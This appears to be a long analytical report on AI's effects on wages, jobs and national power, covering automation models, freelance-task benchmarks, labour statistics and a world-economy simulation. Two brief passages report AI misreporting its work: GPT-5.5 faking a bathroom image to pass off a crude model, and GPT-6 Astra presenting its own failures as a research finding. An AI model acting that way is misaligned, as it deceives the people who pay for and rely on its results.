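Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse when machines can do everything. This is compatible with Restrepo's proof because the two results use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's model, with a fixed stock of machines, wages first rise as automation spreads, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages then fall as machines take over that work too, and end up exactly where they were before any automation. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages drop by about 85% once machines can do roughly 83% of tasks. Restrepo compares the final wage with the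 wage in an economy that has no computing. Today's workers already benefit from two centuries of machines, so their wages could fall a long way without contradicting Restrepo's proof.

If AI also automates research, Korinek and Suh find that the value of an hour's work can rise again, even after people have lost their scarcity premium, because faster innovation makes both people and machines more productive.

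### How quickly the change could come

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in line with it.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If AI automates a large part of the economy quickly but some tasks stay out of its reach, wages collapse and then start to recover in about the ninth year. By then, investment has produced so many machines that the people who do the remaining tasks are scarce again.

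Output eventually grows by 18% a year in the two scenarios with full automation. This figure follows directly from the productivity of capital that Korinek and Suh assume, so it is not a forecast. The wage recovery in the last scenario may be more useful to governments, because a state that saw wages collapse might conclude that its population no longer mattered and be proved wrong a few years later.

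How quickly machines replace workers also depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, firms automate work gradually as they get more computing, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, each breakthrough can replace workers at once, and their wages can drop suddenly.

A shortage of computing power would also benefit its owners. Korinek and Suh show that computing power can earn very high returns after a burst of automation, but once investors have built enough of it, it earns no more than other capital. This suggests that a country's early lead in chips would bring it less income over time, but only if other countries can build or buy chips. A chokepoint in the supply chain could keep returns high for much longer.

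### The case that bottlenecks will slow everything down

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford argue that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back growth for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links". They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))<sup>σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>

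Here s is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise output by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. If 5% of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity in all the others would multiply output by only about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3.

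Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because most studies find that capital and labour are complements. They cite a review that favours 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. One would expect this if computers needed other, scarcer inputs to be useful.

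This is good evidence about past machines, which could do only some tasks, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do the rest. In both Korinek and Suh's model and this one, tasks complement each other, while machines can fully replace people within a task. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks makes the remaining human work very valuable, but it does not show that any will remain.

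In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than on the present trend. In another, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. An infinite income is best read as a sign that growth has become too fast for the model to describe. In the first simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything or will always leave 3% of tasks to people, so a government could not tell from its growth figures which future it was heading for.

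Their measurements are also uncertain. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many were automated in each year. Those estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in American business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

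*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. The two camps could agree on every equation here and still disagree about how soon, if ever, AI will be able to do the last essential tasks.

### Which reasons for needing people will last?

Physical work is the largest obstacle to replacing workers at present. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored 17,893 tasks in American jobs on whether AI could learn them through trial and error, and 43.9% scored zero because they failed a test of physical feasibility. If machines took over all the other tasks and none of these, and each task counted equally, Korinek and Suh's equation would give Q a ceiling of about 52, half of what P produces. But this obstacle only delays replacement. Waymo's cars already do physical work that needed a driver a few years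 ago, and nothing in principle prevents machines from doing plumbing. The delay could still be long, because somebody has to build the robots, and robots cost more to copy than software.

Firms have to change how they work before they can hand whole jobs to AI, which also slows adoption, as it did with electric motors. Competition should eventually force the change, since a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start.

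Some economists expect people to keep setting goals and managing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers invert matrices fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of human researchers could slow AI progress if AI can do only part of the research. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with the same abilities as the AI is worth exactly the cost of one machine, while a worker who is better at coordinating can earn more, even if the AI is better at the work being coordinated. These advantages last only as long as people remain better at these tasks, and nobody has given a strong reason why AI should stay worse at choosing a research question than at answering it.

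Distrust of machines could be a temporary or a lasting obstacle to replacing workers. Patients and courts may reject a machine's judgement because it has no track record, and a good record would gradually remove that objection. In Korinek and Suh's example, it would become difficult to justify leaving cases to human judges if AI were clearly fairer. Others may believe that only a person has the right to send someone to prison. That objection could last, because better AI would not answer it.

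Governments can keep a person or company legally responsible for what machines do for as long as they choose. Requiring a person to examine every decision limits output to what the available people can review. Liability alone sets no such limit, because one person or company can answer for thousands of machines. Strict rules also sacrifice more output as AI improves. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that holds back automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have produced. A state competing with less cautious rivals would find that difficult to sustain.

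Demand for human service is probably the most durable reason people would still have work. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have been stronger since the 1990s, because they want to see what a person can do. Restrepo doubts that this extends to work where results matter, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor to preserve the human touch. Korinek and Suh add that robots might become hard to tell apart from people. Even so, some demand for real human company and performance seems likely to survive. This demand would give people work, but growth would not require a large population, because an economy can keep growing with a fixed number of chess players.

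### When does population stop limiting output?

Population stops limiting a country's output when machines can do every bottleneck task without people, the law allows them to, and the country can keep adding the computing, energy and materials to run them. If even one bottleneck task still needs people, the number of people who can do it limits output. A small country can therefore become very rich by automating nearly everything, while its population still limits how much it can produce.

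Before industrialisation, land was the scarcest input and labour was cheap, according to *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024). Machines and new technology then made labour the scarce input, and wages rose. If AI makes labour reproducible, land, raw materials and perhaps energy could become the scarce inputs again.

Korinek and Suh test this by adding to their model a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10% of income. Even if automation continues at its historical pace and some tasks are always left to people, wages peak after about ten years, and workers lose their scarcity premium after 25 years. Output eventually stops growing, because more machines cannot make up for the missing minerals. In such a world, a thinly populated country with plenty of land, energy and ore would be stronger than its workforce suggests, and a crowded country without them would lose the advantage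 its people used to give it.

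## How much human labour does AI replace today?

In the two-country example, small Country Q overtook large Country P once machines could do about 76% of tasks. Nobody has measured what share of tasks machines can do in a real economy. Researchers have measured how often AI can finish a paid project alone, and whether employers hire fewer people where AI is most useful. The share of paid projects that AI can finish alone has risen about sixteenfold in a year, while total employment has hardly changed.

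### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, a website where businesses hire them. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to fit a recorded voiceover. Another wanted an engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different stone. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A few large projects pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

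An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree 94.4% of the time. The score is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
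| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, currently scores 15.8%, or 38 of 240 freelance projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. News reports in July, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave a score of 16.1%, which covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the testing. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22.

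*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November score, which comes from Anthropic's comparisons. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed about 21.3% of projects and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but it cannot exceed 100%, so this pace must slow soon however good the models become.

Some of the increase comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour and $30 for each project. By July, agents had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. But Opus 4.5 already had much more time and better software than the first agents, and it passed only about 4%. Better models therefore probably account for much of the later rise.

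Using human evaluators matters a good deal. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and anyone who opened its 3D model would have noticed that it was a crude, untextured shape. A business that relied on AI to check AI's work could easily have paid for the fake.

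### What the index leaves out

The 41.3% pass rate is not the share of jobs, or even of remote jobs, that AI can do, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes physical work, projects that need direct contact with the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also overrepresents design, video and audio, because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result.

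*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, raises a more basic objection. Each project comes with a complete set of instructions, whereas an employee usually has to find out what the client wants, search through irrelevant files and remember the company's policies. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that people spend more time planning, delegating and checking, not that AI takes over whole professions. The scores they reviewed are out of date, but their objection is to the projects, so it also applies to Fable 5.2.

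The score also depends heavily on which tasks are tested. OpenAI's GDPval test uses shorter tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals on 71% of them. It passed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects, though it was set to reason for less time on that test. A government estimating how much work AI can do would get very different answers from these two tests.

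Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. Every piece of their work would have needed revision or been unusable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither newer model met the employee standard either.

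This test is closer to a real job, but it is the work of one small research organisation, Epoch AI. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, results on the remaining tasks will understate how well AI can do the whole job.

### What has happened to jobs

The American labour market as a whole looks healthy. Unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025, and 80.7% of people of prime working age had jobs, the same as in October. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, which Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats as ordinary monthly noise. On 14 October the Yale Budget Lab, a university research centre, reported no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects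 on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

An effect on one group of workers could be too small to show up in national totals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It also finds no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

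The 19% is a gap between two groups, not necessarily a fall in employment. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, the gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). The gap could also be consistent with Yale's result. If these young workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% gap would amount to about 0.4% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed among other changes.

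Several details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The gap is largest in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where they mainly use it for help. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and adjust for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, which seems right.

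*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses 34.8 million job advertisements by American public companies. It measures a company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with the weekly number of tokens that agents use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the six-month difference was 4.73%. The decline was mainly in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant change in senior ones.

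Other uses of AI had no measurable effect once the study accounted for agents, which fits the distinction between tools that help workers and systems that do the work. But share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may put a lower value on companies that were about to hire less for other reasons. Companies can also advertise fewer jobs without employing fewer people.

AI shows less sign of harming young workers outside the United States. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified companies that had adopted AI by their advertisements for jobs that involve using it, then compared those companies' foreign branches with similar branches of other companies. Foreign branches are useful for this comparison because a head office's decision to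 adopt AI probably has little to do with the job market where the branch is located.

Junior workers' share of the workforce fell in these branches, mainly because the companies hired additional senior staff. If a branch with 40 junior and 60 senior workers adds ten senior ones, its junior share drops from 40% to 36% without anyone losing a job. Total employment may even have grown slightly. Multinational companies are not typical employers, however, and this method misses companies that use AI without mentioning it in their advertisements.

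*There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises two more signs of an effect, which the *Financial Times* highlighted in November 2026. The financial researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that productivity growth in the three American sectors that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% a year since 2022. A Goldman Sachs analysis found that unemployment was rising more in industries more exposed to AI, including technology, finance and telecommunications.

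Basmajian thinks AI has affected only about 15% of jobs so far. If those are the jobs in these three sectors, the faster growth adds roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity across the economy (0.15 × 2.8). Productivity also rises when a company cuts staff without producing more, so the figures do not show that AI has made these sectors richer. They are also weaker evidence than the payroll study because they are correlations within one country.

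### Why total employment has barely moved

AI can improve a great deal before it is worth using in place of a person. Suppose that a client lets AI try each project first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. This saves money when:

chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of the attempt

Fable 5 could spend at most $150 per attempt in July. If an attempt costs that much, AI has to succeed 24% of the time to break even on a project at the average price of $633, and 75% of the time on one at the median price of $200. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is too low for either. If Fable 5.2's attempts cost the same, its score of 41.3% would be high enough at the average price but not at the median.

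Somebody also has to check the work. If that costs $50, the success rate needed to save money on the average project rises to 32%, and even perfect AI would save nothing on the median project. Real attempts may cost less than $150, and clients can choose the projects that AI does best. Still, the best score rose sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026 and remained too low for this client to save money. Four months later, it was high enough to save money on the average project.

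Once AI does take over some of the work, demand may grow enough to keep people employed. The number of workers a business needs depends on both:

workers needed = demand for the work × share of the work left to people

If AI takes over a fifth of the work in an occupation and lower prices raise demand by a quarter, employment does not change (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Some of AI's output also replaces nobody. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used the two models for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. On Upwork, projects that involve AI have larger budgets and more hours of work, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*.

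Economists who have worked in government disagree about whether AI will reduce the need for economists there. Jason Furman, who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimates that ten people with AI could do much of its analysis. Casey Mulligan, once an economist at the same council, built AI tools in two federal offices and found that they helped increase demand for economists. Both could be right, because officials may request more analyses when each one takes less time.

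Employers have also adjusted slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving their jobs, so its effect on total employment builds up over years. The ADP employment records also end in June 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still 4.2%, so they contain almost no evidence about the effects of models that can complete two projects in five. Today's stable employment is therefore not a reliable guide to future employment.

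### How much states rely on AI now

A company can use AI without relying on it. In an international survey of executives cited by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, 78% of firms use AI, but executives report almost no net effect on employment over three years. They think AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and expect 0.6 over the next three. The American firms surveyed expect to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, roughly 3% of a typical full-time wage. Losing AI would slow work at most of these firms, but they would still have the staff to do it.

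Reliance on AI is probably greatest in software, finance and professional services, where use is heaviest. Robotaxis are a clearer case of full replacement, but they operate in only a few cities. Few comparable figures exist for countries. The World Bank found that 42.7% of American firms and 23.4% of formally registered Indian firms use some form of AI, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. Poor electricity, slow broadband and a shortage of skills may hold India back. On this measure, the United States, which supplies many of the models, also uses AI more than India, which might come to depend on them.

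So far, India's service exporters do not seem to be losing work to machines the way its weavers did. According to the World Bank, trade links between South Asian suppliers and American customers grew faster in industries more exposed to AI. That could change quickly if American firms decide to give the work directly to AI.

A rough calculation suggests that AI is still far from making population irrelevant. An earlier study of American jobs ruled out 43.9% of tasks as physically infeasible for AI, which leaves 56.1%. If AI could do 41.3% of those, as it can with the Remote Labor Index projects, it could do about 23% of all tasks. With the 71% that GPT-5.2 achieved on GDPval, the figure would be about 40%. In Korinek and Suh's model, Country Q could then produce at most 17 to 28 even with unlimited machines, against 105 for Country P. The exact numbers are unreliable because the calculation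 treats a few hundred test projects as representative of the whole economy, but the gap is very wide.

The effect on training could matter to states much sooner. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs, and that senior staff still do the rest. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior staff will come from if junior jobs disappear. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's results suggest that companies outside the United States have not yet cut many of those jobs. If they do, a state that rents foreign AI may have far fewer experienced accountants and programmers in 15 years than it has today. It might then need them to take over the work if the supplier switches the AI off.

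## Does a large population still make a state strong?

China has about four times as many people as the United States, while the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. The less work AI can do, the more population matters. The United States has the advantage in forecasts where AI does far more work than it does today, but these forecasts depend on population more than their headline results suggest.

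### Chips as a workforce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that chips could displace population as a basis of power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, wealth and population size have historically underpinned a state's influence. A large group of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". Power would then depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many chips it has to run it on:

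machine labour = number of chips × useful work per chip

A state's computing power and the work it gets from each AI chip can both grow much faster than its population. A state that wants more workers has to admit immigrants or wait about 20 years for children to grow up. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better models also get more work out of the chips a country already has.

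Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument in one paragraph of a long paper on deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. They say only that chips "may define" a nation's power as AI spreads through the economy, and they do not estimate how much work AI would have to do before that happened. In the two-country example, the country with more machines overtook the one with more people only when machines could do about three-quarters of all tasks.

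### Where the computing power and electricity are

Since 2022, the United States has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Per person, the United States has received about 30 times as much as China. The gap is widening, with the American share at 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

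China's share of AI computing power is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's May 2025 count of AI clusters put China's share at 15%. Even if the true share is several percentage points above 10%, the United States is far ahead.

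Control over AI depends on ownership as well as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and some of it is abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026) show in *AI supply chain country report* that ownership and location can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. They also point out that neither ownership nor location alone gives a government control. A host government can seize a building or cut off its power, and a company's home government can order it to stop serving a customer. The United States can do both for most of the world's AI computing power.

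China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year against about 4,400. So far AI needs only a small part of either supply. The world's AI chips required just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running continuously, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, or 2% of American generation. But if their demand doubled every year, within four years it would reach about a third of current American generation, and China's larger supply would matter much more.

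### A simulation of the world economy to 2100

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy as 17 regions that contain 99% of the world's people. In each region people work, save, retire and die at rates taken from United Nations projections. Their savings flow to whichever region offers the best return. Every year each region chooses between its 2017 technology and a newer one that uses more capital and less labour.

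The simulation represents AI as a rise in capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners of machines, buildings and other capital. In the United States this share was 34% in 2017. It reaches 37% by 2050 if recent trends continue, and 60% in the scenario that Benzell and colleagues call transformative AI.

Each scenario has two versions, one using the UN's 2017 population forecast and the other its 2024 forecast. Between the two forecasts, Chinese births fell so sharply that the projection for China's population in 2100 dropped from about 1.03 billion to 635 million.

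| Share of world output in 2100 | United States | China | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 population forecast, recent trends | 11.2% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| 2017 population forecast, transformative AI | 20.3% | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| 2024 population forecast, recent trends | 14.4% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| 2024 population forecast, transformative AI | 25.3% | 16.9% | 2.4% |

Benzell and colleagues conclude from the last row that transformative AI would restore American economic dominance. But with the 2017 population forecast, China would stay well ahead of the United States even with transformative AI. AI barely weakens the link between population and output in these projections. Losing 38% of its projected population reduces China's output by about 45% with transformative AI, compared with 48% if recent trends continue.

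The reason lies in the production formula. With only one kind of worker, it is:

output = T × K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1 − α</sup>

L is the number of workers, K is capital, α is capital's share of income, and T is how much a region gets out of the same workers and capital. Because capital can move, it flows into a region until it earns the going return, R, which means that K = α × output ÷ R. Substituting this into the formula gives:

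output = L × T<sup>1 ÷ (1 − α)</sup> × (α ÷ R)<sup>α ÷ (1 − α)</sup>

At a given return on capital, a region with twice as many workers produces twice as much, whether capital's share is 37% or 60%. But a higher capital share magnifies a lead in technology. In the simulation, the technology level, T, is 1.32 times as high in the United States as in China in 2100. This lead would make an American worker about 1.6 times as productive as a Chinese worker if capital's share were 37%, and twice as productive if it were 60%.

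The United States also depends on a large population. If it admitted no immigrants after 2025, its population in 2100 would be 268 million instead of 421 million. Its share of world output would then be 9.2% instead of 14.4% if recent trends continued.

The effect of the new population forecast is less certain for the United States than for China. Under the 2017 forecast, the simulation gives the United States 374 million people in 2100, but the UN's figure, which Benzell and colleagues also report, was 447 million. Some of the rise from 11.2% to 14.4% therefore probably comes from this mismatch rather than from the new forecast.

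Shares of output also understate how far the two countries could diverge in power. The Beckley formula measures power as output squared divided by population. Under the 2024 forecast, the United States' score in 2100 is 1.4 times China's if recent trends continue and 3.4 times China's with transformative AI. On this measure, China's extra people count against it unless they produce as much as Americans do.

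### Why low-wage regions adopt late and lose capital

When regions in the simulation choose whether to adopt the newer technology, it is worth least where labour is cheap, because its benefit is that it saves labour. Similarly, a machine that costs $20,000 a year saves money for a firm that would otherwise pay a worker $60,000, but not for one that would pay $8,000. The newer technology also needs more capital, which becomes expensive when rich countries are all trying to buy it.

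More powerful AI therefore delays adoption in most regions. Under the 2024 population forecast, China adopts the newer technology in 2024 if recent trends continue, but not until 2042 with transformative AI. Russia's adoption moves from 2018 to 2034, and Britain's from 2018 to 2029. The United States adopts at once in every scenario. India and sub-Saharan Africa do not adopt it this century.

While some regions wait to adopt transformative AI, investors move their money to those that already have. The worldwide return on capital in 2050 is 7.4%, instead of 2.8% without transformative AI. American output is 90% higher than it would otherwise have been, but world output is only 2% higher, because most of the early American gain comes from capital that would have gone elsewhere. China's output is 17% lower and sub-Saharan Africa's is 20% lower. China recovers after it adopts, and by 2100 it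 produces 39% more than it would have without transformative AI, but sub-Saharan Africa never makes up its loss.

These results depend on several assumptions, including the American lead in technology. Benzell and colleagues set each region's technology level, T, in advance from older projections of long-run growth, and AI does not change it. China's T rises from 37% of the 2017 American level to 104% by 2100, while that of the United States rises to 137%. If China closed that gap, most of the American advantage in output per worker would disappear.

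Capital's share of income is also an imperfect measure of AI. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so capital can replace some labour but never all of it. The simulation therefore cannot test whether Hendrycks and colleagues are right that capital becomes labour and a state can add workers by adding chips.

The long delays in poor countries seem doubtful for work done on a computer. If the cost of AI performance keeps falling thirteenfold a year, the $20,000 machine will cost about $1,500 a year later, and even the firm that pays $8,000 will want it. Robots get cheaper much more slowly, so low wages could protect physical work for longer. But China already installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined, so it does not seem to be waiting for its wages to rise.

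The simulation also assumes that savings can cross borders freely, even between rivals. If recent trends continue, foreigners own over half of the capital in the United States by 2100, while China keeps about a third of its wealth abroad. The two countries then have almost equal shares of world output, but income from its foreign wealth gives China 15.6% of world income, against 13.6% for the United States. The US government might not accept so much Chinese ownership, and the Chinese government might not want its citizens to pay for American data centres. Chinese wealth abroad would also be at risk in a conflict. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

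### Countries that live by selling cheap labour

In 2100, sub-Saharan Africa would have a quarter of the world's people but, with transformative AI, only 2.4% of its output. Until now, a poor country with many workers has had a proven way to become richer, by making simple goods for export and then moving on to more complex ones. South Korea did this after rejecting advice to concentrate on growing rice. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that automation could stop this from working. Export factories brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and technical knowledge all at once, and it is hard to find another industry that would do the same.

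Their model uses the same kind of formula as the simulation, without the differences in technology:

world output = K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1 − α</sup>

wage = (1 − α) × world output ÷ L

The wage is also the price at which a poor country sells its labour to the rest of the world. Suppose the world has two units of capital for each unit of labour, and automation raises capital's share of income from 30% to 50%. World output rises by 15%, but the wage falls by 18%. A country that has only labour to sell becomes 18% poorer, even if nobody there uses AI.

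A government can tax winners to compensate losers within its own country, but no government can do this for the whole world. Wages may recover later as investors build more capital, but Korinek and Stiglitz show that owners of scarce land or minerals could take the gain instead.

Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners, because it has already moved beyond competing on cheap labour. Its shrinking workforce also helps, since some of the people whom machines replace can retire. Their view conflicts with the simulation, in which cheap labour delays China until 2042, but it fits China's heavy use of robots better.

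For countries that still rely on cheap labour, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using AI to raise farm yields, developing tourism and care, and encouraging technologies that need more workers. None of these is an obvious replacement for export factories. Call centres and similar services can earn foreign currency, but Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that firms can often automate the work they can send abroad.

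A poor country can also lose income by using foreign AI itself. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, gives the example of an accounting firm that hands work to a foreign AI agent. Its customers are still local, but part of what they pay now goes abroad. The country has to earn that money by producing goods it can sell to foreigners:

national spending = (1 − m<sub>T</sub>) × tradable output ÷ (g<sub>T</sub> + g<sub>N</sub> × m<sub>N</sub>)

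Here g<sub>T</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the shares of spending that go to tradable goods and to local services that can use agents, and m<sub>T</sub> and m<sub>N</sub> are the shares of revenue that each sector pays to foreign AI suppliers. If tradable output is 100 and both spending shares are 40%, the country can spend 250 without foreign agents. If local services start paying 10% of their revenue to a foreign supplier, the amount the country can spend falls to 227.

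This loss occurs once wages have fallen as low as workers will accept, so that people replaced by agents stop doing paid work. Cheaper services may still let residents consume more, depending on how much of the saving the supplier keeps. Using Brazilian data, Levy Yeyati calculates that more AI in local services reduces the real value the country adds if the supplier keeps over about 15% of the saving, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. The threshold is higher for exporters, at about 66%, because lower costs help them sell more abroad. Nobody has measured what share suppliers keep, so these thresholds do not establish that Brazil is losing money.

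### Soldiers

Large populations have also mattered because they supply soldiers, but machines now do part of soldiers' work. In Ukraine, drones scout, carry supplies and do much of what artillery used to do. Sea drones helped drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea, although Ukraine had almost no warships. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to take over more of this work, and they suggest that new drones or cyberweapons could give one state military dominance without a large army.

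Yet Ukraine ran short of infantry, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25. Drones can stop an advance, but people still hold most positions, repair equipment and police captured towns. Most drones also need crews. Greater autonomy would reduce the number of operators, but Hendrycks and colleagues want people to keep meaningful control over military decisions. That would limit how much autonomy a careful state allowed.

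South Korea may be an early test of whether machines can make up for a shortage of conscripts. It has the world's lowest fertility rate, and its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to around 450,000. The UN expects its population to fall from 52 million to 22 million by 2100. South Korea is rich and has advanced factories and a fortified land border, so if machines can replace missing conscripts anywhere, they can probably do so there.

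### Factories, energy, territory and skilled people

Large states have other advantages that chips do not replace. China accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing and makes most of the world's small commercial drones. A country with excellent AI and few factories would have to buy its robots and weapons from others. But factories also make a country dependent on supplies such as semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

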